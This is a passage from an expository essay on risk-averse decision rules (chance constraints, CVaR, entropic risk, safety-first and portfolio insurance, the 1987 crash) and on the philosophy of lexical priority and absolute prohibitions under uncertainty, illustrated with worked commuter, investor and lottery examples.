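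The two requirements also differ when the graph contains moves that have probability zero in the model. In *Finding Equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) distinguish the lowest payoff that has positive probability from the worst case when chance is treated as an adversary. Allowing zero probability of failure constrains only the first, so it ignores probability-zero outcomes such as a coin landing on its rim.

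### Variance, the worst few per cent and entropic risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, but not its severity. Even if heavy traffic delayed the commuter by seven hours, the coin-toss plan would meet the 5% limit on lateness. Other measures account for the size of losses by replacing the expected value with a single number that reflects risk.

The variance-penalised expectation is μ − λσ², where μ is the expected payoff, σ² the variance and λ the weight given to risk. For travel times, the commuter minimises μ + λσ² instead. The variance is 176 for the car, about 2.25 for the safe train plan and 0 for the bicycle. Of these three, the car is best if λ is below about 0.026, the train if λ is between about 0.026 and 3.35, and the bicycle if λ is higher. Unlike a deadline, a variance penalty also counts unusually quick journeys against a plan.

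Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, show that when all weights are non-negative, some best strategy for this criterion is deterministic and has finite memory. But deciding whether a given value is achievable takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. With that fraction set at 5%, CVaR is about 42 minutes under the safe train plan and 71 minutes under the coin toss. A commuter who wanted to keep that average at or below 60 minutes could still drive on about 30% of mornings.

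Entropic risk gives bad outcomes more weight through an exponential function. For a payoff X and a degree of risk aversion γ > 0, it is

ERisk(X) = −(1/γ) · ln E[e^(−γX)]

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Entropic risk for turn-based stochastic games*, illustrate it with a payoff that is 1, 2, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Its expected value is 3, and its entropic value depends on γ:

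| γ | Entropic value |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.14 |
| Towards infinity | 1 |

As γ grows, the value approaches the lowest payoff with positive probability. Entropic risk therefore ranges from the expected value to a version of Wald's maximin rule.

No value of γ gives the strongly risk-averse rule. In the original coin game, where each toss costs 1, a player who follows that rule and can bear to lose 3 will toss at most three times. A player who maximises entropic value will toss until a head comes up, with no limit on the loss, if γ is below about 0.692, and will never toss if γ is above that. A lost toss lowers the entropic value of every option by exactly 1, so the best choice after a tail is the same as before it.

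The same property makes entropic risk convenient to compute. Baier and colleagues prove that in stochastic games with total payoffs, both players have best strategies that need neither memory nor randomisation. Strategies that optimise quantiles or CVaR need exponential memory even in MDPs, and they can turn reckless after bad luck, because only the average matters once a player can no longer reach the required level. Entropic risk evaluates each state the same way whatever has happened before.

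The exponentials still make the exact value difficult to compute. When all numbers in the formula are rational, including the base that replaces e, Baier and colleagues can decide in polynomial space whether the best value exceeds a given bound. With base e, their method relied on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. By 2025, according to Brice and colleagues, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti had found a method that takes triply exponential time.

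When several players each have their own aims, extreme risk aversion is easier to analyse than moderate risk aversion. Brice and colleagues ask whether a game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing strategy alone) that gives each player a value within a stated range. They show that no algorithm can decide this in general if players maximise expected or entropic value. If each player counts only the lowest or only the highest payoff that has a positive probability, the problem is NP-complete.

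## An investor with a floor under final wealth

A 5% allowance for failure cut about two minutes from the commuter's average journey, but the same allowance can expose an investor to very large losses.

Suppose an investor has 100 and wants at least 90 at the end of the year. Cash earns nothing, and the investor may not borrow. Shares gain 20% with probability 0.60, lose 10% with probability 0.36 and lose 40% with probability 0.04, so their average gain is 6.8%.

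| Amount in shares | Wealth after a 20% gain | After a 10% loss | After a 40% loss | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 105 | 97.5 | 90 | 101.7 |
| 100 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 106.8 |

If the probability of ending with less than 90 may be at most 5%, the investor can put everything into shares, because that probability is then 4%. With a hard floor of 90, at most 25 can go into shares, since 40% of 25 is the 10 the investor can afford to lose. The floor lowers expected wealth by 5.1 and raises the worst outcome from 60 to 90.

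If shares could lose 90% instead of 40%, the investor could still put everything into them under the risk bound, and might end with 10. Under the hard floor, the investor could put only 11.1 into shares.

### Safety first

In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), A. D. Roy proposed choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of ending below a "disaster" level. This is the threshold probability criterion, so with a disaster level of 90 it ranks all portfolios with up to 25 in shares equally, while the strongly risk-averse rule selects the one with exactly 25. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) uses a similar order of priorities, called lexicographic safety first, to model rice farmers' decisions.

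The two rules differ more when no portfolio is safe. If the disaster level is 115, the strongly risk-averse rule has no portfolio to choose from. Minimising the probability of disaster still gives an answer, which is to put at least 75 into shares and rely on the 20% gain. This fails 40% of the time and could lose 30 or more.

Roy's principle guards against such gambles by also requiring expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012, *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*). This rules out a disaster level of 115 in the example, where no portfolio has an expected wealth above 106.8. Chiu and colleagues find that dropping this requirement can lead to a strategy that relies heavily on borrowing.

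Roy's rule can also compare portfolios when all of them carry some risk. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule selects the portfolio with the highest (μ − d)/σ, where d is the disaster level. If d = 90, a fund with a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 8 has a ratio of 2 and a 2.3% probability of disaster. A fund with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 12.5 has a ratio of 1.6 and a 5.5% probability of disaster, so Roy's rule selects the first fund. A hard floor excludes both, because a normal distribution has no lowest value.

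Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, instead maximised expected return subject to a limit on the probability of disaster, which makes the rule an early chance constraint. In the share example, the amount invested changes abruptly with that limit. An investor who accepts a 4% risk can hold 100 in shares, but one who accepts only 3.9% can hold just 25, the same as with a hard floor. (Tossing a coin between the two portfolios would smooth out this step, as it did for the commuter.)

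Shinji Kataoka's 1963 rule, the third, sets a maximum probability of ending below the floor and selects the portfolio with the highest floor that meets this limit. With a limit of 5%, the investor holds only cash, which always leaves 100. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) notes that this tradition assumes investors put survival first, rather than deriving that priority.

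### Investing a multiple of the cushion

An investor who can trade more than once can use portfolio insurance, a family of strategies that buy shares after gains and sell them after losses to keep final wealth above a floor. The simplest is constant proportion portfolio insurance, which Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, credits to Fischer Black. The investor subtracts the floor from current wealth to get the cushion, and holds a fixed multiple of the cushion in shares.

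If shares can lose at most 40% between trades, the highest safe multiplier is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The investor therefore starts with 2.5 × 10 = 25 in shares, as before. The table follows one possible run of three periods, assuming that the three possible results and their probabilities are the same in each period:

| Wealth | Cushion | Amount in shares | Change in share price | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
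| 100 | 10 | 25 | +20% | 105 |
| 105 | 15 | 37.5 | −10% | 101.25 |
| 101.25 | 11.25 | 28.125 | −40% | 90 |

After the third period the cushion is zero, so the investor holds only cash and stays at 90.

In this example, the strongly risk-averse rule gives this strategy, because holding more shares at any point could take wealth below the floor and holding fewer would lower expected wealth. The expected cushion grows by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 0.068 = 1.17 per period, so expected wealth after three periods is 106.0. An investor who bought shares at the start and never traded again could safely buy only 12.8 worth, because three large losses in a row would reduce their value by 78%. Expected wealth would then be 102.8.

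The drawback is that a single 40% loss uses up the whole cushion, and the investor then cannot benefit from any recovery. The chance of such a loss within three periods is 11.5%. With a multiplier of 2, a fifth of the cushion would remain after each such loss.

An investor who also cares about risk above the floor may therefore prefer a lower multiplier. Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva (2024), in *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance*, review the standard theory, in which prices move continuously and investors trade at every moment. If the average return, volatility and interest rate are constant, the best multiplier is

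m = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ is the average return on shares, r the interest rate, σ the volatility and γ the investor's aversion to risk. For example, if shares return 5 percentage points more than cash and have a volatility of 20%, the multiplier is 2.5 for γ = 1/2 and 1.25 for γ = 1.

When cash earns interest, the floor can start lower. *Carbon-Penalised Portfolio Insurance Strategies in a Stochastic Factor Model with Partial Information* (2025) defines the floor as the amount that would grow to the guaranteed sum by the final date. At 3% interest, 66.7 grows to 90 in ten years, so an investor with 100 starts with a cushion of 33.3 instead of 10.

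### How a value-at-risk limit can deepen the worst losses

Economists usually assume that investors maximise expected utility, which gives each extra unit of wealth less weight the richer the investor is. Suleyman Basak (1995) and Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou (1996) studied such investors when their final wealth must not fall below a floor. The best plan is to invest part of the money as if there were no floor and spend the rest on a put option, a contract that pays the difference if the investment ends below the floor.

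Many banks instead limit their value-at-risk, the loss they will exceed only with probability α. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, express such a limit as P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α, where W is final wealth. Setting α to 0 gives portfolio insurance, and setting it to 1 removes the limit. Basak and Shapiro prove that when α is between 0 and 1, an investor can lose more in the worst states than one with no limit.

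The three share results show why. Suppose options let the investor buy a separate payment for each result. A payment of 1 costs 0.40 if it is due after a 20% gain, 0.533 after a 10% loss and 0.067 after a 40% loss. (These prices are consistent with the share price.) The investor has 100 and maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth:

| Restriction | Wealth after a 20% gain | After a 10% loss | After a 40% loss |
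|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 67.5 | 60 |
| At most 5% chance of ending below 90 | 121.9 | 90 | 48.75 |
| Never below 90 | 115 | 90 | 90 |
| Expected-loss limit of 0.5 | 116.25 | 90 | 82.5 |

Without a restriction, the investor spends 36 on the payment after a 10% loss and 64 on the other two. The 5% limit requires a payment of 90 after a 10% loss, which costs 48 and leaves 52 for the other two. The investor cuts both payments by the same proportion, so wealth after a 40% loss falls from 60 to 48.75. This doesn't violate the limit, because the probability of ending below 90 is still 4%, however little the investor has left.

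The worst states also cost the most to insure relative to their probability. Here the ratio of price to probability is 1.67 for the 40% loss, 1.48 for the 10% loss and 0.67 for the gain. Basak and Shapiro show that when the limit binds, an investor leaves exactly the worst states uninsured, up to a total probability of α.

The limit can also encourage risk-taking before the final date. If the investor is close to the boundary between the insured and uninsured states, a large holding of shares might still bring wealth back to the floor. Basak and Shapiro find that the investor may then hold more shares than an investor without the limit.

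Their remedy is to limit the expected loss below the floor, weighting each state by the price of insuring it instead of by its probability. In the last row of the table, the investor ends 7.5 below the floor after a 40% loss. Insuring that shortfall would have cost 7.5 × 0.067 = 0.5, which is the whole allowance. A deeper loss now uses more of the allowance, and the investor keeps more in the worst state than with no restriction. An allowance of zero gives the hard floor.

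Basak and Shapiro also predict that widespread value-at-risk limits make a falling market more volatile. In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extend Basak and Shapiro's model and find that such limits tend to reduce volatility.

### Prices that fall between trades

In the standard theory, a floor holds in every state if prices never jump. The constant-multiple strategy then has no downside risk, as Cont and Tankov (2009) explain in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in the Presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*. The investor sells shares continuously as the cushion shrinks, so the cushion never runs out.

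In real markets, prices can fall before the investor has time to sell. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) shows that wealth ends up below the floor if the share price falls by more than 1/m between two trades. In the paper's model with price jumps, wealth never ends up below the floor with a multiplier of 1, but it does 0.10% of the time with a multiplier of 2 and 5.71% of the time with a multiplier of 4.

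Suppose the investor with 100 overlooks a possible 40% loss and assumes that shares can lose at most 10%. The highest safe multiplier then appears to be 10, so the investor puts the whole 100 into shares. The 5% risk bound allowed the same portfolio, which can fall to 60, but this investor believes it cannot end below 90.

Colaneri and colleagues simulated the strategy with a multiplier of 10 on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 2006 to 2013. The portfolio fell below its floor in the crash of 2008. The strategy then moved everything into the risk-free asset, so the investor missed the recovery that began in 2009. Colaneri and colleagues propose a version that keeps some money in shares after wealth falls below the floor.

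Whether an investor stays within a probability limit also depends on the model. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* shows that investors who ignore or underestimate jumps breach their value-at-risk limit. Those who allow for jumps move closer to portfolio insurance, which reduces the extra losses that Basak and Shapiro found.

### October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that portfolio insurance had played a prominent part.

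The insurers of the time mostly used formulas from option theory rather than a constant multiple, but they too had to sell as prices fell. They mainly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. By October they managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Pension funds that bought this protection typically increased their shareholdings because they expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell.

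The Task Force traced the first falls, which began on October 14, to a large trade deficit and a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. By Friday the market had dropped about 10%. Under a typical model, an insurer had to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall, which came to at least $12 billion of shares across all insurers. They had sold less than $4 billion, so insured funds entered Monday with far more in shares than their models prescribed. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares.

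Other traders could foresee these sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion through futures, more than 40% of the volume excluding market makers, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Together, these sales were a small fraction of what their formulas required. S&P 500 futures fell 29%, further than the shares, so insurers who sold futures got worse prices than they would have for shares.

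For comparison, an investor who uses a constant multiple and could not trade during a 22.6% fall would drop below the floor if the multiple were above 4.4. For a 29% fall, the limit is about 3.4.

Besides leaving out a large price change, the models treated prices as independent of the insurers' sales, which were helping to push prices down. A single small fund might have sold in time, but funds worth tens of billions of dollars could not all do so at once. The Task Force called the market's apparent ability to absorb their sales an "illusion of liquidity". In the terms of a stochastic game, the graph lacked the moves in which other insurers sell at the same time and there are no buyers near the last price, so a strategy could be safe on every path in the graph and still fail in October 1987.

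The Task Force recommended coordinating trading halts across markets. A halt may calm a market, but it also stops portfolio insurers from selling. When the Chicago futures exchange suspended trading the day after the 1987 crash, most portfolio insurers could not trade, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes.

An investor can avoid having to sell by buying a put option, but then has to rely on the option's seller to pay. That week, rumours spread that clearing houses, which guarantee trades, might fail. The rumours were false, but they discouraged some investors from trading.

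The investor with 100 can also choose a multiplier of 1, which means holding 90 in cash and 10 in shares. The floor then depends only on the safety of the cash, and it holds even if the shares become worthless and nobody can trade. Expected wealth is 100.68, compared with 101.7 for an investor who relies on shares never losing more than 40%.

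## Whether it is rational to refuse every chance of falling below the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 10 and a player chooses once between a guaranteed 1,000 and a lottery. The lottery pays 1,000,000, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it pays 9. Its expected payoff is 999,999.999, but a player following the strongly risk-averse rule must take the 1,000.

If the payoffs are in dollars and 10 has no special meaning, refusing is hard to defend, because the player gives up about $999,000 on average to avoid a tiny chance of ending one dollar short. Refusing makes more sense if a payoff of 9 means death, or if an opponent decides when it occurs. If an opponent decides, "one in a billion" only describes the opponent's past behavior. The dispute is about the remaining case, where the bad outcome depends on chance and the player knows its probability.

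### The continuity axiom

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's choices between lotteries maximise an expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must be transitive, so they never run in a circle. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers. The last condition is continuity:

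If a person prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

The strongly risk-averse rule violates continuity. Suppose A pays 1,000,000, B pays 1,000 and C pays 9, and only C is below the threshold. The rule ranks A above B, because both are safe and A pays more, and B above C, because C is unsafe. Continuity requires some probability p that makes the player indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. No such p exists. If p is below 1, the lottery could pay 9 and is therefore unsafe, so the rule ranks B above it. If p is 1, the lottery is the same as A, which the rule ranks above B.

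The same example shows that no finite utility function u reproduces the rule. If the lottery pays 9 with probability ε, its expected utility is higher than u(1,000) whenever

ε < [u(1,000,000) − u(1,000)] / [u(1,000,000) − u(9)]

The right-hand side is positive no matter how low u(9) is. Suppose utility equals money, except that a payoff of 9 has a utility of −10¹⁵. The player then refuses the lottery if the risk of getting 9 is one in a billion but accepts it if the risk is one in ten billion.

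An infinite penalty rules out every risk, but it also makes all risky options equally bad. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives the example of a patient who will die without treatment. A doctor can choose between three drugs that cure the disease but cause a fatal reaction with probabilities 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has a utility of minus infinity, each drug has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory permits the doctor to use any of them.

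### Comparing the threshold first and the payoff second

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if one gives up continuity and keeps the other conditions, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains. The person compares the expected values of these lists lexicographically, so the second value matters only when the first values are equal, and so on down the list.

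Two numbers are enough for the strongly risk-averse rule. The first is −1 if the payoff is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the negative of the probability that the payoff falls below the threshold. The second is the payoff itself.

| Option | Expected first number | Expected second number |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Certain 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
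| Lottery | −0.000000001 | 999,999.999 |
| Certain 9 | −1 | 9 |

The table lists the options from best to worst according to the rule. The player's preferences are therefore consistent, and a critic who calls them irrational has to argue that rationality requires continuity.

Intuitions about continuity conflict. Smith points out that many people would never risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the odds. But many would also take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the drive might kill someone.

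(The match with the rule is not perfect for infinite plays. Lexicographic utility ignores outcomes with probability zero, so for long-run averages it gives the almost-sure version of the guarantee rather than the sure one.)

### When no option is safe

If every option could end below the threshold, the rule as stated doesn't determine which to choose. This may be normal outside a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that anything a person does might cause an innocent person's death.

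The usual reply is to add a fallback rule, but different fallback rules can give very different advice. Suppose the threshold is still 10 and the player has three options:

| Option | Chance of less than 10 | Lowest payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 9 | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000, or 0 with probability 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 999 |
| 1,000,000, or 0 with probability 0.01 | 1% | 0 | 990,000 |

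A player who lowers the threshold until some option is sure to meet it takes the option that guarantees 9. A player who minimises the chance of falling below 10 takes the second option, and one who maximises the expected payoff takes the third.

The independence axiom supports minimising the chance of falling below the threshold. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the player gets 9 or the original choice between a certain 1,000 and the lottery. Both plans are now unsafe, because 9 is below the threshold of 10. By independence, the player should still plan to take the 1,000, because the coin adds the same half chance of 9 to both plans. A player who maximises the expected payoff picks the lottery instead. So does a player who lowers the threshold to 9, because both plans are then safe and the lottery has the higher expected payoff. Only a player who minimises the chance of falling below 10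 still plans to take the 1,000.

In this example, that consistency requires the player to give up about 499,500 on average to reduce the chance of falling below 10 from 50.00000005% to 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a ranking "implausibly fanatical", because it puts any reduction in the probability of a violation ahead of any gain in expected value.

Some comparison between unsafe options is still necessary. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a rule that checks each option separately against a fixed limit cannot always select the less wrongful of two otherwise equal options, because it does not distinguish between them once both exceed the limit. If every drug exceeded the limit, such a rule would give the doctor no basis for choosing the safest one.

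### A payoff just below the threshold

The rule would select the lottery if its bad payoff were 10 instead of 9, but not if it were 9.99. A difference of 0.01 in an outcome that occurs once in a billion times therefore determines whether the player's expected payoff is 1,000 or almost 1,000,000.

The same problem arises in environmental policy. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (Bartha and DesRoches, 2021) uses lexicographic utilities to express the idea that catastrophes deserve special precautions. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) replies that any such model permits cycles of choice, leads to paralysis, or lets the smallest possible difference in value have extreme implications.

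A sharp threshold has the last of these defects, and blurring it can make the player's preferences cyclic. Suppose a player ignores differences of 0.1 in the worst payoff but not differences of 1. Eleven options have worst payoffs of 10, 9.9, 9.8, down to 9, and expected payoffs of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, up to 11,000. The player prefers each option to the one before it, because the expected payoff is higher and the worst payoff is only 0.1 lower. But they also prefer the first option to the last, because a worst payoff of 9 is noticeably worse than 10.

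The best defence of a sharp threshold is that some harms begin at a definite point. Two cars either collide or do not, and a processor either finishes a job by its deadline or misses it. A sharp threshold is harder to defend for an investor with a floor of 90, since 89.99 is hardly worse than 90. A designer choosing such a threshold can first compare the best expected payoffs for several values. For example, a commuter with a 70-minute deadline would have good reason to ask for one more minute, because driving would then be guaranteed to meet the deadline.

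### When past gains change what a player may risk

Now suppose the threshold of 10 applies to the player's total payoff. The player takes the 1,000, expecting no further choices, and then gets the same choice again. This time the rule selects the lottery, because the total cannot fall below 1,009. If the player had known about both choices from the start, they would have entered the lottery twice, since even two bad results add up to 18.

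Past payoffs are relevant to the player's decision because they are part of the total. Only their sum matters, so two players with the same total and the same options face the same decision, however they got there. Taking past payoffs into account therefore differs from honouring sunk costs, where money one can no longer recover influences a decision to which it is irrelevant. People who honour sunk costs also carry on because they have already lost money, whereas the player in the coin game has to stop once they are 3 down.

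The objection has more force when the decision-maker should not be limiting a total in the first place. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers a limit on a jury's total risk of punishing innocent people. A new jury might need to be 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while one that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure. The standard of proof would then depend on who was on the jury. The mistake there is adding up risks across defendants, and a limit on a commuter's total travel time does not have that problem.

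### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Huemer's example comes from a debate about absolute prohibitions, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts are rarely certain of guilt, and Huemer considers three ways to extend the prohibition to uncertain cases:

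- If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict anyone.
- If only certain innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies.
- If a chance of innocence above some cut-off rules it out, acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

The strongly risk-averse rule takes the first approach. It avoids forbidding everything only because its models contain a limited list of possible events.

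Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the trouble with a probability cut-off. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Shooting a skier is right if the skier means to kill, but absolutely forbidden if the skier is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware, and the marksman may shoot only if the chance of hitting someone unaware is below 5%. The marksman may then shoot either skier, but not both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. If each shot is instead judged separately, the marksman may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that would hit both, and it seems absurd that the number of bullets should matter.

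Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the cut-off should apply to the risk each person faces. Both shots are then permissible, with one bullet or two. Huemer answers with a case in which the cut-off is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. The soldier can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The cut-off forbids the first and permits the second, because no inhabitant faces a risk above 10%.

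Limiting the total risk instead would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts convicted only defendants whose chance of innocence was 0.005%, a thousandth of a 5% cut-off, over a million convictions they would almost certainly punish at least one innocent person, and on average they would punish 50.

Another proposal is to ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends absolute priorities by leaving sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the model.

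Smith shows that what a person may do when ignoring small risks can depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a person wants to cure a friend's headache with a pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of which are poisoned, and ignores risks below 2 in 100 million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 10 in 100 million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 100 million, so if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the person may ignore all ten. The same reasoning applies to every harmless pill, so they would ignore every possible outcome.

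Smith's solution is to ignore only abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, so the driver may ignore that risk. Picking a poisoned pill from the pile would not need one, however large the pile, so that risk still counts. This rule prevents anyone from dividing a risk into parts small enough to ignore, but it can also lead to opposite decisions about equally probable deaths. It would not change the decision in the opening example, because an unlucky draw in a lottery needs no special explanation.

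Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a utility of at most 100 for saving any number of lives and −1,000 for killing an innocent person. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never permissible, but a risk of up to 10% of killing one can be, if it saves enough people. This approach avoids an arbitrary cut-off and satisfies continuity, so it cannot justify refusing every risk.

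### The case for absolute constraints

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that an absolute prohibition can rest on the idea that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. The forbidden act then need not be infinitely bad, as critics often assume it must be. Suppose a society could secure its future happiness by torturing a child. If the happiness kept its full value, enough of it would outweigh the torture. But if it has moral value only when people achieve it without such a wrong, adding more happiness makes no difference. Lee-Stronach finds the same structure in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good.

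This is a strong argument against torture that is certain to happen, but it does not rule out a one-in-a-billion risk of it. In all the other outcomes, the society gets its happiness and no child suffers, so nothing cancels the value of that happiness. The defender also has to claim that taking the risk is itself wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one basis for this claim, which is that someone who recklessly endangers another person may violate that person's rights even if no harm results.

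With that addition, the case is strongest when someone imposes a serious risk on others and could avoid it with a modest sacrifice, as with a cruise controller that can always keep its distance from the car in front. The case is much weaker for the player in the opening example, who risks only their own payoff. Anyone who makes the case must also explain why driving to buy painkillers is permissible.

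Huemer prefers to give every wrong a finite weight W, so that a probability p of committing it has weight pW. We can then judge every risk without a cut-off, and the number of bullets no longer matters. But a large enough benefit could then justify torturing the child even when the torture is certain, which defenders of absolute constraints refuse to accept.
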